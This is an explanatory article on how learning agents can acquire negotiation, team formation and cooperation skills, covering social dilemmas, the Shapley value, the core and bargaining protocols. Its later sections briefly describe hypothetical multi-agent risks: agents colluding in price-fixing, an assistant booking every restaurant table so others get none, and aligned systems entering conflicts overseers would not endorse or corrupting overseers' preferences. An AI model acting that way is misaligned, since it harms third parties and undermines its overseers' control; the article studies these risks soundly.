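# How learning agents can acquire the skills of negotiation, team formation and cooperation

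## What is a mixed-motive setting, and which skills does it demand?

In a mixed-motive setting, the participants' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller, or the parties to a coalition government, all gain if they reach an agreement, but each would like the terms to favour itself. Artificial intelligence researchers study how software agents, which are programs that act with some independence, can learn the negotiation, team formation and cooperation skills needed to do well in such settings.

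A small example shows how these skills differ. Three building firms want a contract that will bring $6 million in profit. The job needs 50 crews. Firms A and B have 49 crews each and firm C has 2, so no firm can do the job alone, but any two can. The client will give the contract to the first pair that signs an agreement. The firms must settle which two will work together and how those two will split the profit.

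Team formation means choosing partners. Firms A, B and C each need only one partner, and either of the others will do, so C's position is as strong as A's or B's even though it seems to add little. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) give the example of a parliament where two parties hold 49 seats each, a third holds 2, and a government needs 50. Any two parties can form a government, so the Shapley value, a formula for fair shares, gives all three the same.

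Negotiation means agreeing on terms, and in this case the firms have to negotiate while they are still choosing partners. Suppose A and B are about to split the profit equally, 3 million each. Firm C would get nothing, so it offers A 4 million and would keep 2. Now B would get nothing, so it offers C 3 million and would keep 3. Every possible deal leaves out a firm that could offer one of the partners more, so the offers stop only when two firms sign. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the negotiation protocol, the rules that fix who may propose what, when, and how an agreement comes about.

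Once A and C have signed the contract, they need to cooperate, which here means acting for the joint gain despite a temptation not to. Each could send its best crews, or quietly keep them for other jobs and rely on the partner's effort. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses "cooperation" more broadly, for all the ways in which agents seek to improve their joint welfare, which would include negotiation and team formation.

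### The vocabulary of games

The terms for describing these settings come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The participants are called players, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a player's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses among its actions at random with set probabilities.

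A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. If the three firms fail to agree, each gets 0. A deal between A and B at 3 million each is a Pareto improvement over no deal, because two firms gain and C still has 0. Replacing that deal with one between A and C is not a Pareto improvement, because B loses.

The other basic term comes from the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise its own payoff by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, with *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff, *s*ᵢ\* for its equilibrium strategy and *s*₋ᵢ\* for everyone else's,

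*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ\*) for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s*ᵢ.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one. If each of the three firms demands the whole 6 million and will accept nothing less, no firm can gain by lowering its demand alone, since any partner would still want everything. This deadlock is a Nash equilibrium, although every possible deal would be a Pareto improvement on it. Firms must change their demands together to escape it, and arranging such joint changes is a large part of what the three skills are for.

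### From common interest to conflict

Games range from pure common interest, in which whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, to pure conflict, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. Mixed-motive games are in the broad middle. The exercises in *Mixed Motive Settings*, a course page from the Cooperative AI Foundation, include several cases to place on this range. Robots that move stock around one warehouse are close to common interest. So are two friends who want to meet and cannot communicate, though even a slight difference in where they prefer to meet gives them mixed motives. People who fish the same lake, each to feed a family, are further toward conflict.

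In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling uses a guessing game to show how differently a player has to think under pure conflict and pure common interest. One person names a card from an ordinary deck and another tries to guess it. Picking at random works well if the first wants the guess to fail, but it ruins their chances if the first wants it to succeed. To succeed, both must look for a card that stands out. In Schelling's mixed-motive example, the players must still coordinate, but their interests also conflict. Two players, one in Cincinnati and one in San Francisco, each draw a line dividing a map of the United States. If the lines match, each gets a reward that depends on what lies in their own part; otherwise, neither gets anything. Each wants more territory, but neither can get any without drawing the line the other expects.

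A second distinction is whether the players' payoffs have a fixed sum. In a zero-sum game, they always add up to zero (or to some other constant, which makes no strategic difference). In a general-sum game they need not, so the players can gain or lose together. A two-player zero-sum game is pure conflict, and each player has a strategy that guarantees it a certain result whatever the opponent does. It can therefore play well without working out who it is facing. In a general-sum game, the best policy depends on the co-players, the other participants in the game. There can also be several equilibria, some better for everyone than others.

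With a third player, even a game of pure conflict can give some players a common interest. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other, because whatever one player gains the rest must lose. But Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that an alliance of some players can still benefit all its members at the expense of those outside it. The three firms are nearly in this position. Their payoffs total 6 million whichever pair signs, and only a failure to agree changes that total, yet every pair has a common interest against the firm it leaves out.

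Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of games with two players and two actions each. Ranking each player's outcomes from best to worst gives 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest, so few are pure conflict. This count doesn't show how often each kind of game occurs in real life. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare there too, and everyday experience gives that belief a good deal of support.

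Schelling also noticed that tests of people on such games can confuse doing well with beating the opponent, as in chess. In a mixed-motive game, a player does well by raising their own total, so one who gives up 2 points to make the other lose 3 is 2 points worse off. The same mistake is possible when scoring software.

### Social dilemmas

Mixed motives do not always harm the group. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a football team whose members receive a bonus for each goal they score. A player may now shoot when passing would be wiser, so team-mates can rely on each other a little less, but scoring still helps the team. If the other side's manager offered a far larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, the act that pays the player would ruin the team's result. This second situation is a social dilemma, in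 which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but greed or fear gives each a reason not to.

The exact definition uses two players who each either cooperate or defect, and four payoffs. *R*, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate. *P*, the punishment, goes to each when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets *T*, the temptation, and the cooperator gets *S*, the sucker's payoff. The game is a social dilemma if

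- *R* > *P*, so both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
- *R* > *S*, so each prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating alone;
- *T* > *R* (greed: defecting against a cooperator pays best) or *P* > *S* (fear: against a defector, it is better to defect too), or both.

Three classic games satisfy these conditions in different ways. The payoffs in the table come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). The last column lists the Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises.

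| Game | *R* | *S* | *T* | *P* | Reason to defect | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear | both cooperate; both defect |

The first row fits the position of A and C after they have signed for equal shares. If both send their best crews, each earns 3 million. If only C does, A earns 4 million from the contract and its other jobs, while C bears the cost and ends with 0. If both hold back their best crews, each earns 1 million. Whatever C does, A earns 1 million more by holding back, and the same is true for C. So both hold back and earn 1 million each, although they could have earned 3 million each.

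Leibo and colleagues add a fourth condition, 2*R* > *T* + *S*, which rules out games where two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. If *T* were 7 and *S* were 0, for example, alternating would bring each player an average of 3.5, more than the 3 from steady cooperation. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma "strict" when it meets the fourth condition, but regard the first three as the important ones for alliances. Using one set of letters also assumes that both players face the same payoffs, but a firm with 49 crews and a firm with 2 may well face different ones. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore states the conditions with separate payoffs for each player.

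### Binding and non-binding agreements

A binding agreement has an outside enforcer, such as a court or a computer program that controls the payments. A non-binding agreement is a promise that its maker can break. Suppose A and C's contract fines a partner 2 million for holding back its crews. The temptation *T* falls from 4 to 2 and the punishment *P* from 1 to −1, while *R* and *S* stay at 3 and 0. Each partner now does better by sending its best crews, whatever the other does, so there is no longer a dilemma.

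When nothing enforces their agreements, players can still talk, but according to *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012), they keep to joint plans "only if doing so is rational for them". The effect of a promise therefore depends on the game. In the Stag Hunt, a promise to cooperate can be enough, because a player who trusts the promise has no reason to defect. Talk can also settle a game of Chicken if the players agree on who gives way. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise changes nothing, because defecting gives a higher payoff even against a partner who keeps its word. Repeated play can change this, because a partner can retaliate in later rounds against a player who breaks a promise.

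Cooperative and non-cooperative game theory differ in whether groups can make binding agreements, not in how friendly the players are, so their names easily mislead. Cooperative game theory assumes that groups can make such agreements, and Nash imagined an umpire who enforces them. It studies which groups, called coalitions, will form and how they will share what they earn. Non-cooperative game theory assumes that each player decides alone.

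### Agents that learn

A reinforcement-learning agent finds its policy by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that the designers attach to results they want. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximize the expected total of present and future rewards, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, the value that Leibo and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

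In their experiment called Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam that removes the other agent for a while after two hits. Firing earns no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or where a removed rival stayed away for long, and less where apples were plentiful or absences short. They were not programmed to be aggressive, but learned to fire because removing the rival left more apples for them. Here "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies, since no single move counts as either. To test for a dilemma, the researchers matched peaceful and aggressive policies against each other and took *R*, *S*, *T* and *P* from the total rewards, which formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

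When several agents learn at once, each one's environment changes as the others learn. If learning programs bargained for the three firms, A's program might learn that C accepts 2 million. Meanwhile, C's program might learn that B will pay 3 million and start refusing 2 million. A's experience would then be out of date, even though the rules had not changed. Independent learners, which learn from their own rewards and treat other agents as part of the environment, cannot anticipate this because they do not reason about how their co-players learn. Du and colleagues report that such learners often fail to settle on stable policies. Agents are commonly trained together through self-play, in which an agent plays against or alongside copies of itself. Its co-players then improve as it does, but they also share its habits, which unfamiliar agents may not.

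A language-model agent is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers wrap the model in a program that gives it a written account of the situation and the messages so far, then turns its written reply into a move. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this greatly widens the choice of actions, because an agent that can write any text can give reasons, propose a side deal or bluff. Like any other player, the agent has a policy, in this case a rule that leads from what it reads to what it writes. But much of that policy comes from human writing, including accounts of bargaining and broken promises, before the agent has earned any reward in the game. Developers can then add reinforcement learning. In SPIRAL, a system that Hao and colleagues describe,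 two language-model agents play zero-sum language games against each other over many turns while training continually updates the model.

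## Why build these skills deliberately?

AI researchers have long studied zero-sum games like those in SPIRAL, and have built strong programs for backgammon, chess, go, poker and StarCraft. Dafoe and colleagues argued in 2020 that this work had left a gap. They proposed a field called cooperative AI, whose researchers would work directly on the skills of finding and securing joint gains rather than wait for those skills to appear as a by-product of other progress.

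### The argument of 2020

Opportunities to gain by cooperating are common and valuable. A driver who wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic needs another driver to make room, and that driver will do so only if the first driver is sure to keep moving. Governments would all gain from sharing disease surveillance and pooling medical supplies, but each may break such an agreement in a crisis.

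Situations with no joint gain seem to be rare. Most of the 144 two-player games counted earlier contain some common interest, and Dafoe and colleagues add that even players with opposed interests can reach a deal if one can pay the other. Suppose outcome X is worth 10 to one firm and nothing to its rival, while outcome Y is worth nothing to the first firm and 1 to the rival. The firms rank the outcomes in opposite order, but if the first can pay its rival 2 in return for X, they end up with 8 and 2, which both prefer to Y.

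AI researchers had nevertheless given pure conflict a good deal of attention. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers about several agents into common interest, mixed motives and conflict, then counted citations to each group. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, the fields behind the famous game-playing programs, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to conflict games, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Even in those two fields, most citations went to other kinds of multi-agent work. The researchers say the keywords are a rough proxy, and citation counts measure attention better than effort.

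The last premise is that timing matters. Cooperation depends heavily on vocabularies, norms and protocols that people settled on long ago, and these are hard to change once everyone relies on them. If developers deploy many agents before anyone has thought about how the agents should deal with each other, a poor convention could become permanent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes a small demonstration of how conventions can clash. The researchers gave two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 extra training on what to do when an emergency vehicle approaches. One copy learned a US rule to pull over to the right, and the other an Indian rule to pull over to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the specialised pair failed to clear a path 31 times, while models without the extra training failed twice. This shows that two agents can each follow a sensible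 rule and still block the road, but it doesn't indicate how often such clashes will arise, because the researchers created this one deliberately.

### Why success at zero-sum games does not carry over

Two-player zero-sum games attracted researchers partly because their mathematics is convenient. A penalty kick in football is a simple example, since the kicker wants a goal and the goalkeeper wants to prevent one. The table gives the chance of a goal. Its numbers are invented, and both players' directions are from the kicker's point of view.

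| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 50% | 90% |
| Kicker shoots right | 80% | 60% |

If the kicker shoots left with probability *x*, the chance of a goal is 0.8 − 0.3*x* when the goalkeeper dives left and 0.6 + 0.3*x* when the goalkeeper dives right. The kicker's worst case is the smaller of the two. It is best where they are equal, at *x* = 1/3, which gives a 70% chance of a goal whatever the goalkeeper does. By the same reasoning, a goalkeeper who dives each way half the time holds the kicker to 70%. The two guarantees meet at one number, and this is true of every finite two-player zero-sum game:

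max*ₓ* min*ᵧ* *u*(*x*, *y*) = min*ᵧ* max*ₓ* *u*(*x*, *y*),

where *x* and *y* are the players' mixed strategies and *u* is the first player's expected payoff. A minimax solution is a pair of strategies that achieves these guarantees, and it is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can do better by changing alone.

Dafoe and colleagues list three consequences of this. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the solution in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the payoff table. If there are several equilibria, they are interchangeable, so a player can take its strategy from any of them without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. Because the guarantee holds against any opponent, a program that comes close to equilibrium by playing against itself is also safe against unfamiliar opponents.

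None of this holds in Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives way. If each plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, both defect and get 0. A cautious player can guarantee itself 1 by cooperating, but that is well short of the 3 each would get if both cooperated. To do better than 1, a player has to form a view of the other player and usually also influence what the other expects.

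A program trained only on two-player zero-sum games never gets a reward for finding joint gains, because these games contain none. Methods developed for such games can still be useful in mixed-motive games. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique from poker research, adjusts a strategy by tracking how much better the actions not taken would have done. Researchers later used it to improve play in mixed-motive games, but the agents still needed mixed-motive games to learn from.

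### Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions

Dafoe and colleagues divide the ability to cooperate into four capabilities. One of these, understanding, means taking proper account of the consequences of actions and of how other agents will behave, including the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. In their example, a researcher wants to work on the same problem as a colleague and does not mind whether it is C or D. The colleague prefers C and will choose it in any case. The researcher gets 1 if they choose the same problem, −0.1 if she works on C alone and 0 if she works on D alone. If she thinks the colleague will choose C with probability *p*, then C is worth *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) to her and D is worth 1 − *p*, so she should choose C only if *p* is above about 0.52. If she thinks *p* is lower, she works on D alone, and both do worse than if they had worked together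 on C, which was the best outcome for each of them.

A conversation would have prevented that. Communication needs some common ground, such as a shared vocabulary, and it becomes harder as interests diverge. In Chicken, one driver can announce that they will go straight, and the other can pretend not to have heard. When words are not credible, a costly signal sometimes is, because it is too hard to fake. The textbook example is a good grade in a hard course, from which an employer learns more about a student's ability than from the student's own claims.

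Commitment is the ability to make promises or threats that others have reason to believe. In the building contract, if firm A binds itself unconditionally to send its best crews, firm C can hold its own back and earn 4 million instead of 3. But suppose A binds itself to send them if and only if C does. C then earns 3 million by sending its best crews and only 1 million by holding them back, which removes the dilemma. Such conditional commitments are harder to construct. They may rest on a reputation the player wants to keep, a trusted third party, a contract, or hardware that others can verify.

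Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that shape the game, for example by making players meet again or by fining those who break agreements. Unlike the other capabilities, they belong to a whole population. An agent can learn to recognise and follow a norm, but it cannot create one alone. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. If he is right, training individual agents can solve only part of the problem of cooperation.

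### One principal or several

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an agent to do what its principal intends. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" coordination problem, because the principal's wishes take priority over the agent's. When alignment succeeds, principal and agent have a pure common interest. Cooperative AI takes principals' wishes as given and mostly concerns "horizontal" problems, in which the wishes of several principals count.

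In *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, Kraus (1997) distinguished agents that work toward the same goal from self-motivated agents that try to maximise their own benefit. She imagined several companies with buying and selling agents on the web. Two agents from the same company share a goal, and the company can set rules for both. A buying agent and a selling agent from different companies want different things but may both gain from a deal, and their designers can agree on a protocol in advance. A selling agent that deals with a human customer can rely less on such a protocol, because people prefer a less structured exchange.

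One of Kraus's projects shows how much work a designer then has to do. Several information servers had to agree on where to store new datasets. They took turns proposing an allocation, which the others could accept or reject, and any server could end the talks by leaving. Kraus and her collaborators proved that the servers had simple, stable strategies that led to efficient agreements without delay. They first had to choose a suitable bargaining model, work out its equilibria under new assumptions, find quick ways to compute strategies, and specify each server's payoffs, which game theory assumes the players already know. The servers did not have to learn how to bargain, because theorems had identified good strategies for a protocol that all of them followed. Designers can rarely do this work in advance for open systems with many kinds of agents, which is a large part of the case for agents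 that learn.

Clifton (2020) arrived at a similar programme because he was concerned about catastrophe. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he asks how very powerful AI systems, or people using them, might end up in destructive conflict. He draws on Fearon's work on why rational states go to war even though war is costly. The states may be unable to commit to a peace settlement, they may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide.

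Clifton sets the last explanation aside with an example. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by *c*. War is worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If they instead award the territory by a random draw with the same odds, the first gets an expected *pd* and the second (1 − *p*)*d*, so each is better off by *c*. The draw works only if both sides accept the same value of *p* and the loser hands over the territory. That leaves private information and commitment as the main obstacles, which correspond closely to the capabilities on the 2020 list. Clifton also argues that the losses from failed bargaining could grow enormously with the power of those involved.

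### Agents that already act for different parties

Much of this was speculative in 2020. Since then, some agents have begun to trade on behalf of people with different interests. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models represented both buyers and sellers in a one-week marketplace for employees at the company's San Francisco office. TechWyse's *Anthropic’s Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers* dates the experiment to December 2025 and reports that Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents of 69 employees closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. The stakes were low, the traders were colleagues, and a single company had made all the agents. Still, the experiment shows that agents can complete ordinary sales between people without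 a designer working out the bargaining strategy beforehand.

Such cases remain the exception. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* described most current multi-agent systems as teams under a single principal, with systems of many principals only beginning to emerge. The call funds test environments, research on agent networks, infrastructure that lets agents identify and trust each other, and oversight. It therefore gives more weight to the settings where agents interact than a list of individual skills would suggest. The foundation's 2025 grant round emphasized evaluating agents, and its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. For example, an agent may be able to keep an agreement but still tend to break it. The foundation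 also prefers to support skills that raise welfare in many settings over those equally useful for deception or threats.

Hammond and colleagues organise the risks by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure among agents with the same goal. Conflict is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for any other. Collusion is cooperation that others have reason not to want, such as price-fixing. Their work supports the 2020 argument but is not an independent check on it, because Hammond is the foundation's research director and Dafoe and Clifton have both served as its trustees.

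### Would general capability be enough?

Building these skills may need no special effort, because agents that reason and write better may also bargain better. Project Deal gives this view some support. Some of its agents ran on Opus, a stronger Claude model, and others on Haiku, a weaker one. VPN Central reports that Opus agents completed about two more deals on average, got $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. Both price differences are more than a tenth of the average deal's value, which was about $22. But a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. The extra deals would be a joint gain if nobody would otherwise have made those trades, and the averages do not show whether that was the case.

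Hammond and colleagues accept the objection for one type of failure, miscoordination among agents with the same goal, which they expect to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. But they warn that conflict and collusion may become more common, since more capable agents may pursue clashing goals more effectively. Their example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Restaurants depend on few people going to that trouble by hand, and if everyone had such an assistant, nobody could get a table.

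Better reasoning can even undo existing cooperation. Suppose two players know that their Prisoner's Dilemma will last exactly ten rounds. Both defect in the tenth because there is no later round in which to reward or punish anyone. Since both foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this reasoning extends to the first round only if each player knows that the other knows the length of the game, and so on through enough levels. Players who reason less deeply may continue to cooperate and earn more.

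Hammond and colleagues note that capable systems could search through more possible settlements, monitor agreements and act as mediators. General progress therefore seems likely to bring much of the understanding and communication that agents need. It helps less with commitment and institutions, because a promise has value only if others can check it, however clever its maker is. Customers will also readily pay for an agent that gets a good price, but no single customer has much reason to pay for a reputation system that all agents could use. The Cooperative AI Foundation likewise expects market forces to solve some of these problems but not others.

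### Would aligned agents be enough?

An agent needs cooperative skills even if it faithfully serves its principal, because it can still fail to cooperate when cooperation would benefit the principal. If building firms A and C each hand their decisions to a perfectly aligned agent, both agents hold back the best crews for the same reason the firms did. Each firm then gets 2 million less than it could have had, although neither agent has disobeyed its principal.

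Hammond and colleagues make the stronger claim that capable, aligned agents can produce arbitrarily bad outcomes no matter how similar their objectives are. A simple game makes this plausible. Two agents each get 100 if both switch to a new protocol, 1 if both keep the old one, and 0 if they differ. Their interests are identical, yet both keeping the old protocol is a Nash equilibrium, even if the 100 becomes a million. Being able to talk should let agents escape this trap, but the building firms' agents would also need a binding agreement.

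The objection is stronger if alignment means more than obedience. Some writers use the word for systems that do what is good for people in general, and an agent that cared about both firms would not hold back the crews. It would still have to learn what the other firm wanted and whether it could trust the other agent. A single agent acting for all the principals would remove the bargaining between agents, but its designers would have to decide how to weigh the principals' wishes against each other, which is much the same dispute.

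Aligned agents could also refer hard cases back to their principals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* considers how highly capable aligned systems might still enter conflicts their overseers would not endorse. Developers might lock in a design that cannot solve problems of information and commitment, and discover the flaw too late. The systems might unintentionally corrupt their overseers' preferences, or a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to correct a misunderstanding. These scenarios are hypothetical, and a principal with time to answer a question could prevent many ordinary failures. But consultation takes time, and it helps only if the principals can reach an agreement and make it hold.

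Skilled agents help less when their principals want to fight. Hammond and colleagues suggest that not deploying agents in such cases may at least avoid making the conflict worse. They think that few disputes are truly zero-sum, and that well-meaning people often end up in conflict anyway.

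## What does game theory say about sharing gains, and what does it leave open?

Players who want an agreement still have to divide the gains. In the parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats, a government needs any two of the three parties. Suppose the parties enter a room one at a time in random order, and the party whose arrival completes a majority gets the whole benefit of governing. That party is always the second to enter. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so on average each gets one third of the benefit. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s as a measure of what a game is worth to each player.

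The Shapley value is a solution concept, a rule that picks out predicted or recommended outcomes of a game. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) treats it mainly as a recommendation, and the core, another solution concept, mainly as a prediction. Neither concept includes offers, refusals or deadlines, which is useful when nobody knows how the players will bargain but a weakness when the way they bargain decides the result.

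### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory describes a game by its characteristic function *v*, which gives for each coalition *S* the amount *v*(*S*) that its members can earn together. In the simplest version, members can pass money freely among themselves. Serrano points out that the function also assumes players outside a coalition cannot reduce what it earns. This assumption fits a fixed-price contract better than a market in which rival groups undercut each other.

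Bachrach and colleagues analyse a game that is large enough to show the theory's limits and can be illustrated with building firms. Two large firms have 2 crews each and three small firms have 1 each. A contract worth $20 million needs 5 crews, so *v*(*S*) is 20 if the firms in *S* have at least 5 crews between them, and 0 otherwise. The winning teams that need every member are both large firms with one small firm, or one large firm with all three small ones.

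For *n* players, the Shapley value of player *i* is

φᵢ(*v*) = (1/*n*!) Σ_π [*v*(*S*_π(*i*) ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*_π(*i*))],

where the sum runs over all *n*! orders π in which the players could join, and *S*_π(*i*) is the set of players who join before *i*. The bracket is what *i* adds on arrival. Here, a small firm adds 20 if the firms before it have exactly 4 crews, and otherwise nothing. In 4 of the 120 orders, the firms before it are the two large ones. In another 12, they are one large firm and the other two small ones. The small firm's share is therefore 16/120, or 0.133, which is $2.67 million. (The original paper has 13.333 at this point, which is a misprint.) The two large firms split the rest equally, so each has a share of 0.30, or $6 million. A large firm has twice as many crews as a small one but 2.25 times the Shapley value.

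Shapley did not simply propose the averaging formula. He derived it from axioms, conditions that a division should meet, which makes it an axiomatic solution. There are several equivalent lists, and a common one has four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players can earn together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition they might join get the same share.
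- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are combined into one, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* folds the null-player condition into efficiency and so lists three. Either way, only Shapley's formula satisfies them all.

A second parliament shows how the axioms fix the shares. Party A has 50 of the 100 seats, B and C have 25 each, and a government needs 51. A can govern with either of the others, but B and C cannot govern together. The shares follow from three simpler games, each with a prize of 1. In the first, a coalition wins if it contains both A and B. In the second, it must contain A and C, and in the third, all three parties. Symmetry, efficiency and the null-player condition give A 1/2 in each of the first two games and 1/3 in the third. Adding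 the parliament to the third game gives the same characteristic function as adding the first two games. Additivity therefore gives A 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 in the parliament, and B 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6. C also gets 1/6.

Most people would accept the first three conditions as part of fairness. Additivity is harder to defend as fair, because it ties a player's share in one game to its shares in other games that the players may never play.

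### The core

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. If *xᵢ* is player *i*'s share, a division of *v*(*N*), the amount that all the players can earn together, is in the core if

Σ_{*i*∈*S*} *xᵢ* ≥ *v*(*S*) for every coalition *S*.

According to Serrano, the economist Francis Edgeworth described the idea of the core in 1881, before game theory existed as a field. In the parliament with 50, 25 and 25 seats, the core contains a single division, which gives A everything. If C got anything, A and B could gain by leaving C out and sharing the whole prize between them. If B got anything, A and C could do the same to B. The Shapley value gives B and C 1/6 each, so it is outside the core.

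In the five-firm game the core is empty. A division in the core would have to give the full 20 to any team that can win the contract, leaving 0 for every firm outside that team. But each firm is outside some winning team. One large firm and the three small ones can win without the other large firm, and the two large firms and one small firm can win without the other two small ones. Every firm would then have to receive 0, although there are 20 to share.

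In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Shapley separately proved a theorem that determines when the core is empty. Serrano interprets it in terms of time-sharing. Suppose that each firm could divide its time among several teams, and that a team working for part of the time earned the same fraction of 20. Each of the three teams made up of both large firms and a small one could work for 1/5 of the time, and each of the two teams with one large firm for 2/5. Every firm would then be busy all of the time, and the teams would earn 7/5 of 20, or 28, in total. The core is empty because this total is more than the 20 actually available, so the firms cannot all receive what their possible teams would justify.

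Serrano interprets an empty core as a sign of strong instability because, whatever division is proposed, some coalition can upset it. The original three building firms are in this position, so their counteroffers never end. But people do sign contracts in such situations, and the core doesn't show who will sign them or on what terms.

### How the protocol changes the shares

Bachrach and colleagues add a bargaining protocol. In each round, one of the five firms is chosen at random as proposer, each with probability 1/5. The proposer names a winning team and a division of the 20 in whole millions. If all its partners accept, the game ends. If any partner refuses, a new round begins, unless that was the last round, in which case every firm gets nothing. Backward induction solves such a game by working out what happens in the last round, then using the result to work out the round before it.

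In the last round, a partner that refuses gets nothing, so it accepts 1. The proposer wants as few partners as possible, so a large firm picks the other large firm and one of the small ones, and a small firm picks both large ones. Either way, the proposer gives two partners 1 each and keeps 18.

Suppose there is only this one round. A large firm proposes with probability 1/5 and keeps 18. Every other proposer includes it in the team, so it gets 1 with probability 4/5. Its expected payoff is 18/5 + 4/5 = 4.4, or 0.22 of the total. A small firm also gets 18 with probability 1/5, but it can receive an offer only from a large firm, which picks it one time in three. Its expected payoff is 18/5 + (2/5 × 1/3) = 3.73, or about 0.187 of the total. The two kinds of firm do almost equally well because nearly all the money goes to the proposer, and every firm is equally likely to propose.

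With two rounds, a large firm that refuses the first offer can expect 4.4, so it accepts nothing below 5. A small firm that refuses can expect 3.73, so it accepts 4. A large proposer now pays 5 to the other large firm and 4 to a small one, and keeps 11. A small proposer pays 5 to each large firm and keeps 10. A large firm's expected payoff rises to 11/5 + (4/5 × 5) = 6.2, and a small firm's falls to 10/5 + (2/5 × 1/3 × 4) = 2.53.

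A third round reverses this. Large firms now accept no less than 7, while small firms accept 3. A large proposer therefore prefers three small partners, who must be given 9 in total, to one large and one small, who must be given 10. Small proposers likewise pick the other two small firms and only one large firm.

| Rounds allowed | Large firm's share | Small firm's share | Team that forms |
|---|---|---|---|
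| 1 | 0.22 | 0.187 | both large firms, one small |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.127 | both large firms, one small |
| 3 | 0.215 | 0.19 | one large firm, three small |
| Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.133 | not specified |

With four rounds, the firms again hold out for 5 and 4, so the result is the same as with two. The result keeps alternating as the number of rounds grows. Bachrach and colleagues report shares of 0.315 and 0.124 for ten rounds, using a formula that does not round the acceptance levels.

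The characteristic function, and therefore the Shapley value and the core, are the same in every row of the table, so the differences in shares come from the protocol alone. For ten rounds, Bachrach and colleagues also found a strong correlation between Shapley values and equilibrium shares across many sets of weights, and they note that the shares depend on the number of rounds. The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable first guess at bargaining power when nobody knows the protocol, but it does not reliably predict the outcome of a particular negotiation, since one extra round can remove most of a large firm's advantage.

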